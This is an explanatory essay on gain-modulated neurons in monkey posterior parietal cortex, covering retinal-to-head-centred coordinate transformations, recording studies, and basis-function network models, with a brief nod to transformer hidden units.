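# Parietal gain fields and basis-function neurons: what gain-modulated units represent, and what follows for transformer MLP neurons

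## From retinal position to head-centred position

The posterior parietal cortex lies towards the top and back of the brain, between areas that deal with vision and areas that prepare movement. In monkeys, many of its neurons respond to a spot of light at one place on the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye. The strength of the response depends on where the eyes or head point, and neuroscientists call this dependence a gain field. The standard explanation is that these neurons help work out where things are relative to the head, body or hand. What each neuron represents, if anything, is much less settled. A similar question arises about the hidden units of transformers, the artificial neural networks behind current language models, because those units also combine signals between an input and an output.

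### The practical problem

When someone looks straight at a lamp on a desk, its image falls on the fovea, the small central part of the retina. If she then glances at the door, the image moves to another part of the retina, even though the lamp has not moved. She can still reach over and switch the lamp on without looking back, so the image's position on the retina cannot be enough to guide her hand.

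Besides the object's retinal position, the brain mostly needs information about posture. According to Henriques, Medendorp and colleagues, to reach for an object the brain must find the object's directions relative to the two foveae, then account for the positions of both eyes in the head and of the head itself, because turning the head changes the distance between the eyes and the shoulder. Andersen and Buneo (2002), in *Intentional Maps in Posterior Parietal Cortex*, work out the error that results from ignoring posture. Suppose an animal plans a reach to a remembered spot in the dark, stores the plan relative to its line of sight, and then moves its eyes before its arm. If nothing corrects the plan, the reach will miss by the size and direction of the eye movement, so a 20° glance produces a 20° error.

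Patients with parietal lesions can have optic ataxia, which makes them misjudge the location of things they reach for, often with no basic defect of sight or movement. Andersen and Buneo take this as a sign that the parietal region matters for converting sensory information into movement. This conversion has several starting points, because people reach for things they see, hear or feel. Vision begins with positions relative to the eye, hearing with positions relative to the head (the ears do not turn with the eyes), and touch with positions relative to the body.

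### Reference frames and a simple sum

A reference frame is the origin and axes used to specify a position. At the same moment, a lamp can be 20° to the right of the line of sight in a retinal, or eye-centred, frame and straight ahead of the nose in a head-centred frame.

In one dimension, left and right only, the two are easy to connect. Let r be the lamp's retinal position, meaning its angle from the line of sight. Let e be the eye position, the angle of the line of sight from straight ahead of the head. Rightward angles are positive. The head-centred position a is then

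a = r + e

| Retinal position r | Eye position e | Head-centred position a |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0° | 10° |
| −5° | 15° | 10° |
| 10° | 15° | 25° |
| −5° | 0° | −5° |

The top two rows have different values of r and e, but the lamp is in the same direction from the head, because 10 + 0 and −5 + 15 both equal 10. The first and third rows have the same retinal position, but the lamp is in different directions from the head. Determining that direction therefore requires both r and e.

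Adding the angle of the head on the trunk to the head-centred position gives a body-centred position. Further steps give an arm-centred position and finally the joint angles that bring the hand to the target. Pouget and Sejnowski (1997), in *Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions*, describe this sequence but argue against treating it as a description of how neurons are connected. Dividing the calculation into stages, each with its own population of neurons, is convenient for analysis, but it need not be the most efficient method or the one brains use.

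The sum is also only an approximation, because eyes rotate up and down and about the line of sight as well as from side to side, and rotations in three dimensions do not add like numbers. Tweed (2007), in *Sensorimotor optimization in higher dimensions*, gives the example of a chess knight. Turning the knight 90° right and then 90° down leaves it in a different orientation from making the same turns in the opposite order. Addition gives the same result in either order, so it cannot describe these turns. It does work for turns about a single axis, where 10° right followed by 20° right equals 20° followed by 10°.

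The difference can be measured in behaviour. Tweed describes a task in which people in a rotating capsule tried to keep their eyes on a target, now invisible in the dark, while the capsule turned them 10° anticlockwise and 60° to the left. The eyes should finish pointing right and slightly up if the anticlockwise turn comes first, and right and down if it comes second. Perfect compensation requires a vertical difference of 10° between the two final eye positions, and five people averaged 10.3°, so that reflex, at least, does not rely on plain addition. Addition is adequate for the present purpose because Pouget and Sejnowski judge it reasonably accurate for angles below 40°, the range that experiments on parietal neurons typically use.

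### Neurons respond in curves

A second complication, more important for what follows, is that nothing in the visual system holds the number 10. A visual neuron responds to stimuli within a region of positions, called its receptive field, and it responds most strongly near the middle. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) uses the term "tuning curve" for how a neuron's firing depends on some variable. For position on the retina, the curve is often roughly bell-shaped. If the bell has a standard deviation of 10° and a peak response of 1, a stimulus 10° from the peak produces a response of about 0.61, and one 15° away produces about 0.32.

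One such neuron is a poor guide to where the lamp is. If its peak is at 0°, it responds equally to a lamp at −10° and a lamp at 10°. A neighbour with its peak at 10° responds very differently to the two, so the pair's responses can be used to distinguish the two positions. Kriegeskorte and Wei make the same point about neurons tuned to the orientation of an edge.

Receptive fields can also be used to test a neuron's reference frame, by keeping the lamp still while the eyes move. The neuron is eye-centred if its receptive field moves with the eyes, staying fixed to the retina, and head-centred if the field stays put relative to the head. The test does not always give a clear answer. *Coordinate transformation approach to social interactions* describes neurons with "intermediate" frames, tied to a position between one body part and another. Some neurons may not use a bodily frame. Uchimura,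 Kumano and Kitazawa (2024), in *Neural Transformation from Retinotopic to Background-Centric Coordinates in the Macaque Precuneus*, looked for neurons in three monkeys that code position relative to the visual background.

Gain is a multiplier on a tuning curve, so doubling it doubles the response at every position and leaves the peak where it was. A linear readout is a later unit that multiplies the activity of each earlier unit by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Researchers use linear readouts to test what information is easily available from a population of neurons. For instance, Stocks and Hamker (2025), in *Bridging Conflicting Views on Eye Position Signals*, looked for fixed weights that would recover the direction of the eyes from simulated parietal neurons. When such weights exist, a later neuron could extract the information in one step. Stocks and Hamker also doubt that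 any biologically plausible mechanism could reliably extract eye position where a linear readout fails. That may be justified for their model, but it would be too strong as a general rule about what neurons can extract, as the lamp example shows.

Suppose one set of neurons responds only to retinal position and another set only to eye position. A later neuron should have a head-centred receptive field with its peak at 10°, using the same bell as before. Can a linear readout of the two sets produce it? Whatever the weights, the weighted sum splits into a part that depends only on r and a part that depends only on e:

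output = F(r) + G(e)

In the table, the outputs for the top two rows add up to F(10) + G(0) + F(−5) + G(15), and those for the bottom two rows add up to F(10) + G(15) + F(−5) + G(0). These are the same four terms, so the two totals must be equal. But the neuron should respond fully in each of the top two rows, for a total of 2. In the bottom two rows the lamp is 15° from the peak, so the total should be about 0.65, and no choice of weights can produce both totals.

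Adding eye position to retinal position r to get head-centred position a becomes a nonlinear problem when neurons represent both the inputs and the answer with bell-shaped responses. The difficulty comes from the bell-shaped answer. If the later stage needed only a firing rate that rose in proportion to a, adding would work well enough, because a weighted sum of many bell curves can approximate r itself. But some neurons do have bell-shaped responses to head-centred position. Pouget and Sejnowski point to cells in the premotor cortex and the putamen, two structures concerned with movement, whose visual receptive fields stay attached to a patch of skin. When the patch is on the face, the visual field has to keep its place relative to the head wherever the eyes look. Something nonlinear must therefore happen between the retina and such a cell. The leading proposal is that gain-modulated neurons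 supply this nonlinearity by acting as basis functions, a set of functions whose weighted sums can approximate almost any other function.

### Vehicle, content and misrepresentation

Whether those in-between neurons represent anything is partly a philosophical question, and philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. In a car's fuel gauge, the position of the needle is the vehicle, and its content might be that the tank is half full. If the float in the tank sticks, the needle can stay at half while the tank is empty. This is misrepresentation, which occurs when a state's content is false of the situation the state occurs in.

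Representation is a demanding notion because it requires the possibility of error. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, considers a toy theory, which nobody holds, on which a state represents whatever causes it. On this theory, the gauge's needle at half means "half full, or empty with a stuck float", which is true in both cases, so the gauge could never be wrong. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, makes the general point that a theory that cannot assign a state a definite content also cannot determine when the state misrepresents.

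Martínez separates the question of what makes something a representation from the question of what its content is. A gauge counts as a representation partly because a driver reads it. Tree rings track a tree's age, and a forester can use them, but nothing in the tree does, so Martínez finds it awkward to count them as representations for the tree. On the approach he describes as the most popular, a producer makes the representation and a consumer uses it, and both have biological functions.

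Egan's example of vehicle and content is an adding machine. A physical system adds if there is a mapping from its states to numbers such that the states mapped to 2 and 3, say, cause it to go into the state mapped to 5. The inputs and output in the lamp example fit this scheme. Activity in the retina maps to −5, an eye-position signal maps to 15, and activity in a head-centred cell maps to 10. But Egan's mapping covers only the addends and the sum, not the machinery that gets the system from one to the other, which includes the gain-modulated neurons.

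### Three views of the units in between

On the conjunction view, each unit represents a combination of conditions, such as "there is a stimulus at this place on the retina and the eyes are pointing in this direction". On the population view, only the pattern of activity across many units represents something, such as the lamp being 10° to the right of the head. On the no-representation view, the units help turn input representations into output representations but represent nothing themselves.

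Neuroscientists often write in ways that fit one of these views without meaning to take sides. Stocks and Hamker describe model neurons that respond to combinations of stimulus and eye-position signals, which sounds like the conjunction view. Andersen and Buneo hold that groups of parietal cells code locations in a distributed way, for other groups to read out in various reference frames, which is close to the population view. The no-representation view comes from philosophy. William Ramsey, whose conditions on a theory of representation Egan sets out, holds that if internal states are "mere causal relays", the theory no longer involves representation. He therefore asks what any candidate representation does beyond relaying.

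All of this is hard to decide for a unit between input and output, partly because its activity is ambiguous in a way that a retinal neuron's is not. Suppose a unit has the bell-shaped curve used above, and its gain is twice as high at one eye position as at another. It then fires at the same rate for a lamp at the peak of its receptive field with the eyes in the low-gain position as for a lamp about 12° off the peak with the eyes in the high-gain position. If that rate has a content, it is not obvious which of the two situations would make it true, or whether both would.

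We must also choose which point in the causal chain a unit represents. Martínez's constraints on theories of representation include that representations should be able to concern distant things, so that activity in a visual area can represent the yellow of a taxi and not merely the activity of the area before it. Egan raises a corresponding worry about theories that tie content to causes, since the cat and the cat-like pattern on the retina both lie in the chain that leads to the internal state. A gain-modulated unit has two branches in its causal chain, one leading back through the retina to the lamp and the other to a signal about the animal's own eyes. Its content therefore has at least two candidates even before we choose between nearer and more distant causes.

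How a unit's output is used does not straightforwardly settle what the unit represents. In Pouget and Sejnowski's model, the same units feed an eye-centred readout, useful for moving the eyes, and a head-centred readout, useful for reaching to the face. They conclude that the pool of neurons contains several reference frames at once and that each readout extracts only the one it needs. A theory that derives a unit's content from the readout that uses it would then have to give the same unit two contents, give it a content so thin that both readouts can share it, or assign the content to the population instead.

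## What recordings in parietal cortex show

Most of what researchers know about gain fields comes from one kind of experiment. A monkey with its head fixed looks at a small light while a second light appears elsewhere on the screen and an electrode records a single neuron. The experimenters can move both lights together, which changes where the eyes point but keeps the second light on the same patch of retina.

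### The effect of gaze

Andersen and Mountcastle (1983), in *The Influence of the Angle of Gaze*, recorded from area 7a, on the outer surface of the posterior parietal cortex, in 11 monkeys. The monkeys watched a fixation light and released a key when it dimmed, in return for a drink. Meanwhile, a 6° square of light flashed or moved at a set distance from the fixation light. One neuron responded strongly to a square 10° above the fixation light when the monkey was looking 20° left and 20° down. It responded far less to a square in the same position relative to the fixation light when the monkey was looking 20° right and 20° up.

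Of the 72 neurons tested this way, 44 (61%) changed their responses significantly with the direction of gaze. The true share is probably higher, because the experimenters tested many of the other 28 with gaze shifts of only 10°, and some only along a single line. They also compared each neuron's responses at two directions of gaze 20° apart, generally on the steepest part of its curve. The median ratio for 38 neurons was 3.8, which they convert to a fall of 73%, or 3.65% per degree. Their abstract gives an average of 78% for the same 20° shift. Because both figures describe the steepest part of the curve, they are a poor guide to the effect of an arbitrary 20° shift in gaze.

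In about half the neurons, the response rose or fell steadily as the eyes moved along a line. In the rest, it was either highest or lowest when the monkey looked straight ahead. As a group, the neurons with steady changes showed no clear preference for one side, even within a single hemisphere.

Several other things change when a monkey looks elsewhere on a flat screen. The background falls on a different part of the retina, so Andersen and Mountcastle repeated the test in darkness with 12 neurons, and the gaze effect remained. The distance to the fixation light and the brightness of the square also change, so they compared positions equally far from the centre of the screen, where both were the same. The responses still differed. *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations for visual-motor integration* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988) describes another test of the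 background's influence, in which the lights stayed in place in a lit room and prisms made the monkey turn its eyes. The background then had the same retinal position at each angle of gaze, and 11 of 12 neurons still showed the gaze effect.

The receptive field could instead be head-centred, in which case moving the eyes and the square together would carry the square out of the field and reduce the response without any change in gain. Andersen and Mountcastle could check this in 25 of the 44 affected neurons by finding a border of the receptive field at different angles of gaze. The border always moved with the eyes by the appropriate distance, although in a few neurons the field also widened when the response grew. The fields were so large that in 19 of the 25 neurons they could find only the border nearer the fovea. One border is enough to rule out a field that stays fixed to the head,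 but it is weaker evidence against a field that moves nine tenths as far as the eyes, particularly when the stimulus is 6° wide.

The gaze effect also depended on what the monkey was doing. When the animals were alert but had no task, only 5 of 48 neurons showed it, though 32 still responded to the light. Of the 18 neurons tested in both conditions, nine showed the effect during the task and none showed it without one. Andersen and Mountcastle concluded that the effect comes from the systems that control attention and gaze, and probably not directly from sensors around the eye, which should signal its position whether or not the monkey has a task. The usual description of these neurons, as a retinal response scaled by eye position, leaves out this dependence on the task.

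### Scaling or adding

Andersen, Essick and Siegel (1985), in *Encoding of spatial location by posterior parietal neurons*, supplied the measurements behind the usual formula. Andersen and Zipser reprint their results for four neurons, each tested at a series of retinal positions along a line through the middle of its receptive field. The experimenters did this at two or more eye positions, with eight repetitions at each point. The height of the curve changed with eye position, but its peak and symmetry did not. Andersen and Zipser write the firing rate A as a product:

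A = G(eₓ, e_y) × W(rₓ, r_y)

W is the response profile over horizontal and vertical retinal position, and G is a gain that depends on horizontal and vertical eye position.

Suppose a neuron with the bell-shaped curve used earlier fires 40 impulses a second at its peak when the eyes point left and 20 when they point right. Turning the eyes right could either halve the neuron's response or subtract 20 impulses a second from it. Both explain the rates at the peak, but they predict different rates everywhere else. If the response is halved, a stimulus 15° off the peak should produce about 13 impulses a second with the eyes left and 6.5 with them right. If 20 impulses a second are subtracted, the neuron should be silent at that position with the eyes right.

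Experimenters usually map a gain field by keeping the stimulus at the most effective retinal position and varying only the direction of gaze, usually over nine positions in a three-by-three grid. This can show that eye position changes the response, but not that the change is multiplicative. To test that, they have to map the receptive field again at other eye positions, which takes much longer per neuron. The evidence for the multiplicative formula therefore comes from fewer neurons than the evidence for gain fields.

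Andersen and Zipser make their most detailed comparison for a single neuron. They plot its recorded responses against eye position and the stimulus's head-centred position, next to a simulation that multiplies a bell-shaped curve by a sloping line. The plots look similar, and Andersen and Zipser judge the simple product sufficient. The neuron responded best to a stimulus 20° below straight ahead of the head, but only when the monkey was also looking down. A head-centred neuron would have responded to that location wherever the eyes pointed, and they say they never found one in their recordings.

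The bell-shaped curve is a simplification. Pouget and Sejnowski cite an average receptive-field radius of 22° in area 7a, and Andersen and Zipser describe fields that cover the fovea and the periphery about equally and sometimes have several peaks. Multiplying such a field by a gain doesn't change its shape, so the formula can hold even when W is irregular. But when fields are this large or irregular, "a stimulus at this retinal place" can be a rather loose description of what drives the neuron.

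### How flat are gain fields?

A neuron's gain field is a tilted plane if its response changes by one fixed amount per degree of horizontal eye movement and another per degree of vertical movement. Andersen and Zipser tested for this in 87 neurons, 16 of which had no gain field for the visual response. A plane adequately described 39% of the remaining gain fields. Another 38% had a significant tilt but departed from a plane, typically because of a bump, and 23% had no significant tilt and were usually peaked.

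Andersen and Zipser thought that only about half of the neurons with both a tilt and a departure from a plane looked planar. By their estimate, 45% of gain fields were neither planar nor nearly planar. That is much closer than the 23% to the earlier finding that about half the neurons responded most or least when the monkey looked straight ahead.

Andersen, Bracewell and colleagues (1990), in *Eye Position Effects on Visual, Memory, and Saccade-Related Activity*, extended the measurements to the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). LIP lies next to 7a inside a fold of the cortex and has strong connections to centres that control saccades, the quick eye movements that shift gaze. Two monkeys fixated a light while a target flashed for 300 milliseconds. They had to remember the target's location for 400 or 700 milliseconds, then look there in darkness when the fixation light went out. A single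 trial could thus show a response to the target, activity during the delay and a response around the time of the saccade.

The experimenters found the best direction for each of 91 neurons, 55 in LIP and 36 in 7a, and then had the monkey make the same 15° saccade from nine starting positions. In another test, of 56 neurons, the monkey made saccades in more than one direction from different starting positions. Eye position changed the size of the responses but not the preferred direction. The table gives the shapes of the gain fields, calculated from each neuron's total firing.

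| Activity | Neurons with a gain field, out of 91 | Planar | Partly planar | Not planar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 68 | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Memory | 58 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| Saccade | 71 | 49% | 41% | 10% |

When Andersen, Bracewell and colleagues ran 100 sets of random firing rates through the same analysis, 93 showed no gain field and only 2 showed a planar one, so chance does not explain these numbers. Within single neurons, the visual, memory and saccade gain fields tended to slope in similar directions. Eye position therefore seems to strengthen or weaken a neuron's activity in much the same way whether the monkey is seeing a target, remembering it or moving its eyes towards it. Across the population, the slopes were spread fairly evenly over all directions.

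The choice of total firing makes a large difference, however, because many of these neurons fire before any target appears, at a rate that depends on eye position. When Andersen, Bracewell and colleagues subtracted this background, the number of neurons with a visual gain field fell from 68 of the 91 to 43. For some neurons, then, much of the apparent gain field was a change in firing that preceded the stimulus. The researchers preferred total firing because it is the signal a neuron sends to other neurons. That is a good reason for using it to study what later neurons can use, but the subtracted figures are the relevant ones for testing whether eye position scales the response to light.

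The effects also look smaller than in the 1983 study. In area 7a, the average visual response was 11.3 impulses a second with the eyes straight ahead, and it changed by 0.19 for each degree of horizontal eye movement. Moving the eyes from 15° on one side to 15° on the other therefore changed the response from about 8.5 to 14.1, a difference of 40% of the maximum. Andersen, Bracewell and colleagues give an overall average of 42% for such a 30° range, but the 12 values they list for the two areas average about 37%. The six values for 7a average 42%, and those for LIP about 32%.

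Even 42% over 30° is well below 73% over 20°, but the two studies calculated these figures differently. Andersen and Mountcastle subtracted the background, which makes a given change proportionally larger, and used the steepest part of each curve. The later figures include the background and come from straight-line slopes along the horizontal and vertical axes, whichever way the gain field tilts.

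### Why nine positions are too few

In *Spatial Representations in the Parietal Cortex May Use Basis Functions*, an earlier conference paper, Pouget and Sejnowski note that about 80% of gain fields had a planar component, but they think the data show only that the gain is monotonic, not that it is linear. A monotonic gain keeps rising or keeps falling as the eyes move in one direction. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, is also monotonic.

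A grid of nine positions contains only three horizontal eye positions, such as −20°, 0° and 20°. Consider a sigmoid gain centred on 0°, with the steepness that Pouget and Sejnowski use in their model:

G(e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−e/8))

The sigmoid's values at the three positions are 0.08, 0.50 and 0.92, which lie exactly on a straight line. This would be true at any steepness, because the sigmoid is symmetrical about its centre. To distinguish the sigmoid from the line, an experimenter has to measure between or beyond the grid points. At 10° the sigmoid is at 0.78 and the line at 0.71, a difference that normal variability in a neuron's firing could easily hide. At 40° the line is at 1.35, while the sigmoid is still just below 1.

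A sigmoid with its centre off to one side is easier to detect. If the centre is at 16°, the three values are 0.01, 0.12 and 0.62, so the middle value falls well below the line joining the other two. With clean enough data, the neuron would count as partly planar. Some neurons in the table's partly planar column may therefore have sigmoid gains, and so may some in the planar column. A planar classification means only that the departures from a plane were not statistically significant, and noise makes them less likely to reach significance.

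Pouget and Sejnowski say that the clearest sign of a nonlinear gain would be a response that levels off within the normal range of eye positions. They see this in several published gain fields but add that a rigorous statistical analysis was still needed. The question matters to them because the basis-function model requires nonlinear functions of the inputs.

### Head, limbs and distance

Recordings made with the head fixed can't show whether a neuron that uses eye position contributes to a head-centred, body-centred or world-centred calculation, because the three frames don't move relative to one another. Andersen, Snyder and colleagues (1993), in *Coordinate transformations in the representation of spatial information*, summarise a then unpublished experiment by Brotchie, Andersen and Goodman that varied both head and eye position. About half of the neurons in 7a and LIP with an eye-position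 gain field also had a similar gain field for head position. The two gain fields sloped the same way in each neuron, so a neuron that responded more as the eyes turned left also responded more as the head turned left.

In one dimension, such a neuron's response can be written W(r) × G(e + h), where h is the angle of the head on the trunk. The sum e + h is the direction of gaze relative to the trunk, which is the posture signal needed to compute a body-centred position. *A model of multiplicative neural responses in parietal cortex* (Salinas and Abbott, 1996) also describes the responses of area 7a as multiplied by a combined eye and head signal.

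The other half of the neurons are harder to interpret. Andersen, Snyder and colleagues suggest that parietal cortex may hold two representations, a head-centred one in neurons with only eye-position gain and a body-centred one in neurons with both eye- and head-position gain. But they also point out that artificial networks trained only to find body-centred positions often develop some units that receive eye and retinal signals but no head signal. One might therefore expect a single body-centred system to contain both types of neuron too, so counting them cannot show whether parietal cortex holds one representation or two.

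Head position can mean the angle of the head on the trunk, which sensors in the neck muscles signal, or the position of the head in space, for which the vestibular organs of the inner ear signal movement and tilt. Turning only the head affects both signals, while turning the whole animal affects only the vestibular one. Andersen, Snyder and colleagues proposed using the vestibular signal to look for vestibular gain fields, which could support a world-centred representation. They also cite human evidence that neck signals affect where people see things. Vibrating a neck muscle activates its sensors much as turning the head would. People then see a stationary light move, and point too far in the direction it seems to move.

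According to Andersen and Buneo, neurons in at least two parietal regions have response fields in retinal coordinates whether the animal sees or hears the target, and whether it will reach or make a saccade. Eye, head and limb position all change the gain of these fields. The auditory system first locates sounds relative to the head, so some earlier stage must have combined the sound's position with eye position to produce a retinal field.

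Researchers have also found gain fields for distance. The eyes turn inwards to look at something close, and the angle between them is called vergence. Andersen, Snyder and colleagues describe LIP neurons that respond most strongly to a particular difference between the images in the two eyes. Changing the vergence angle changes how strongly these neurons respond, but not which difference they respond to most.

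### Tuning that shifts

In some neurons, a change of posture moves the tuning curve as well as, or instead of, scaling it. The intermediate reference frames mentioned earlier belong to neurons whose receptive fields move only part of the way with the eyes or another part of the body. For eye position, this can be described by adding a number k to the formula:

A = G(e) × W(r + ke)

When k is 0, the receptive field is eye-centred. When k is 1, it is head-centred, since r + e is the head-centred position. The field of a neuron with k = 0.5 moves 10° relative to the head for every 20° the eyes move. Such a neuron can also have a gain field.

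If an experiment keeps the stimulus at one retinal position, a shift of the receptive field can look like a gain change. Suppose the stimulus is at the peak when the monkey looks straight ahead. If k is 0.5, a 20° eye movement in either direction leaves the stimulus 10° from the new peak, so the response falls equally both ways even if G is constant. The experimenter would see a gain field that peaks when the monkey looks straight ahead, like some of those described in 1983.

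However, shifts are unlikely to explain most of the effect. Suppose the receptive field has the average radius that Pouget and Sejnowski cite, and that by radius they mean the distance at which the response falls to 37% of its peak. A half-way shift would then reduce the response by only about 19%, and even a completely head-centred field would reduce it by only about 56%, compared with the typical fall of 73%. Andersen and Mountcastle also saw field borders move with the eyes. Partial shifts could still account for some of the weaker peaked gain fields, particularly in neurons whose field borders nobody could map.

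Shifts in tuning are clearer in brain areas more directly involved in movement. In work that Andersen, Snyder and colleagues review, Caminiti and colleagues recorded from motor and premotor cortex while monkeys reached in similar directions from different parts of the space in front of them. Individual neurons varied considerably, but across the population, preferred directions rotated by roughly the same angle as the arm's working area, as expected in an arm-centred frame. If these neurons had only gain fields for arm position, their firing strength would have changed but their preferred directions would not.

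In an early report, Graziano and Gross found a less clear case in premotor cortex and the putamen. Moving a limb switched some visual receptive fields on or off and moved one edge of others. An extreme gain field could switch a receptive field on and off, while a moving edge suggests a shift, but they had not mapped the fields in enough detail to distinguish gain from shift. In general, a neuron's apparent reference frame depends partly on how many stimulus positions and postures the experimenter has time to test.

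### Gain fields outside parietal cortex

Eye position changes visual responses in many other parts of the brain. Andersen, Snyder and colleagues list visual area V3a, the pulvinar (part of the thalamus), and premotor and prefrontal cortex in monkeys, and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure involved in eye movements, in cats. Where experimenters had tested enough eye positions, the gain fields were usually linear. Viewing distance also changed the strength of responses in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, though that experiment could not separate the effects of vergence and lens focus. *Characteristics of Eye-Position Gain Field Populations Determine Geometry of Visual Space* describes gain fields as widespread, and perhaps ubiquitous, in both main visual pathways through the cortex, including the ventral one, which researchers associate mainly with recognising objects.

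Gain fields in parietal cortex fit the idea that the region converts visual positions into a form that can guide movement. But similar modulation occurs in areas concerned mainly with recognition, which suggests that a gain field alone is weak evidence for that function.

Cassanello and Ferrera (2007), in *Computing vector differences using a gain field-like mechanism in monkey frontal eye field*, recorded from the frontal eye field, a region that helps control saccades. They found that eye position modulated both visual responses and activity before saccades in a way that suggested multiplication. A model with bell-shaped receptive fields and a gain that was linear above a threshold accounted for much of the variation. The slope of the gain tended to be negatively related to a neuron's preferred retinal position, so neurons with receptive fields further to the right tended to respond more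 as the eyes turned left.

A neuron that added retinal and eye position should show the opposite pattern, with its response growing as either position moves to the right. Pouget and Sejnowski predict the same for parietal cortex if its neurons encode the sum directly, but they doubt that the relation there is strong because some neurons prefer opposite directions. A negative relation is more natural if the neurons help compute a difference between positions, as Cassanello and Ferrera's title suggests. We may therefore learn more about a population's function from how its receptive fields and gains are paired than from the existence of gain fields.

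### How a neuron could multiply

A neuron can multiply without a special mechanism for it. In the artificial network that Andersen and Zipser compare with their recordings, each unit adds up its inputs and passes the total through a sigmoid. Whether the result looks like multiplication depends on where the total falls on the curve. The table shows this for the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−x)), where the visual stimulus and the eye-position signal each add 1 to the total input x.

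| Input before either signal | Response to the stimulus, no eye signal | Response to the stimulus, with eye signal |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 to 0.018 | 0.018 to 0.047 |
| −1 | 0.269 to 0.500 | 0.500 to 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.953 to 0.982 | 0.982 to 0.993 |

At the low end of the sigmoid, the stimulus multiplies the output by about 2.7 without the eye signal and by about 2.6 with it. This is close to true multiplication because the sigmoid is nearly exponential there, and exponentials turn sums into products. In the middle, the stimulus adds 0.231 with or without the eye signal, so the eye signal changes the background but not the visual response. Near the top, the eye signal raises the background and shrinks the visual response, because the unit is already near its maximum output.

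Andersen and Zipser studied neurons whose total firing, background plus visual response, had a planar gain field. In 28% of them, the background and the visual response rose and fell together as eye position changed. In 48%, the visual response changed with eye position while the background, which was usually low, stayed about the same. In the remaining 24%, the relation was more complicated, and the two sometimes changed in opposite directions even though their total remained planar. A neuron that sums its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function can produce both approximate gain fields and many of the exceptions to them.

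Real neurons may get the same result in other ways. If neurons with similar receptive fields excite one another, the circuit can amplify a small eye-position input mainly in the neurons the stimulus is already driving. Background synaptic input, the steady excitation and inhibition a neuron receives from others, can also change how steeply the neuron's firing rate rises with the strength of its main input.

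## How gain-modulated units work as basis functions

In 1988 David Zipser and Richard Andersen trained a small artificial network to convert retinal positions into head-centred ones, and found that its hidden units closely resembled neurons from area 7a. This suggested that gain fields are useful for the conversion, but didn't explain how they help. Pouget and Sejnowski proposed their basis-function model to explain this.

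### The Zipser–Andersen network

The network has three layers. As Andersen and Zipser describe it, the input layer has 100 units with bell-shaped receptive fields, spaced 8° apart in a ten-by-ten grid covering the retina. Four more input units carry eye position, and their activity rises or falls steadily as the eyes move horizontally or vertically. All 104 send signals to a middle layer of hidden units, so called because they are neither the network's input nor its output. Each hidden unit passes its summed input through the sigmoid described earlier. Together, the hidden units drive two or four output units, whose activity should rise or fall steadily with the stimulus's head-centred position.

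The weights started at random values. On each trial, the network received a retinal position and an eye position, and a procedure called back-propagation compared its output with the correct answer. Working backwards from the output, the procedure calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusted every weight to reduce it. After about 1,000 trials the error was smaller than the 8° between neighbouring retinal units, and it became tiny with further training. Only the output units had targets, so the procedure did not specify what the hidden units should respond to.

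After training, the hidden units had receptive fields that stayed fixed to the retina, and eye position changed the strength of their responses in a roughly planar way. These fields were large and sometimes oddly shaped, as in area 7a. Background activity and the visual response mostly rose and fell together when training could adjust each unit's threshold. When Andersen and Zipser fixed the thresholds, background activity was often low and hardly changed. Both patterns occur in the recorded neurons. In a separate account of the work, Zipser estimates that the hidden units matched about half the neurons in the area, which he had not expected.

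Zipser (1989), in *The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation*, compares the gain fields of the hidden units with those of parietal neurons. For total activity, all the hidden units had planar gain fields, compared with 80% of the neurons. For the visual response alone, the share of hidden units with planar or monotonic gain fields was 78% when the output units' activity rose or fell steadily with head-centred position, and 36% when the output units had bell-shaped head-centred receptive fields. The share among the neurons was 55%, between these two figures, which would fit a suggestion by Andersen and Zipser that parietal cortex may serve both kinds of output.

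Some of this likeness comes from the network's design rather than its training. If the eye-position inputs are linear, each degree of eye movement changes a hidden unit's total input by a fixed amount, and the sigmoid turns that into activity that only rises or only falls. Over the 40° range that Andersen and Zipser tested, this activity will often look like a plane whatever the weights are. For the same reason, such a network can't produce peaked gain fields for total activity. Andersen and Zipser suggest that neurons with peaked gain fields may not take part in the conversion.

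Training had a clearer effect on the receptive fields, making them smoother. But the most irregular receptive fields in area 7a looked more like those of untrained hidden units than those of trained ones.

The training procedure seems to matter less. Back-propagation requires a detailed error signal for each weight, which is hard to imagine in a brain. In *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan instead used reinforcement learning, which relies on an overall measure of success. Their network behaved much like both the back-propagation networks and the recorded neurons.

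A more serious obstacle to learning what gain fields are for from the original network is that, as Zipser acknowledges, it was more elaborate than the task required. A weighted sum of the inputs is enough to produce an output that simply rises with head-centred position. Pouget and Sejnowski say that for such an output the hidden units use a "vectorial code", in which each unit's activity reflects how far the stimulus lies from the head's straight-ahead in that unit's preferred direction. A bell-shaped output is a better test of what gain fields are for because it requires a nonlinear computation.

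### Nine cases and nine units

To see how multiplication helps, suppose that retinal position r and eye position e can each be −10°, 0° or 10°. An output unit should fire only when the lamp is straight ahead of the head, that is, when r + e = 0. The table gives the required output for each of the nine cases.

| | e = −10° | e = 0° | e = 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = −10° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| r = 0° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
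| r = 10° | 1 | 0 | 0 |

We can use nine product units, one for each cell of the table. Each unit multiplies a retinal response, which is 1 at one retinal position and 0 at the others, by a gain, which is 1 at one eye position and 0 at the others. So exactly one unit is active for each combination of retinal and eye position. The output unit needs a weight of 1 from the three units on the diagonal and 0 from the other six.

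We can produce any other table of outputs just as easily, by using its entries as the weights. For instance, to build an output unit that fires whenever the lamp is at the centre of the retina, we give each unit in the middle row a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. The nine units are a basis for this miniature world because their nine weights can set the nine outputs independently.

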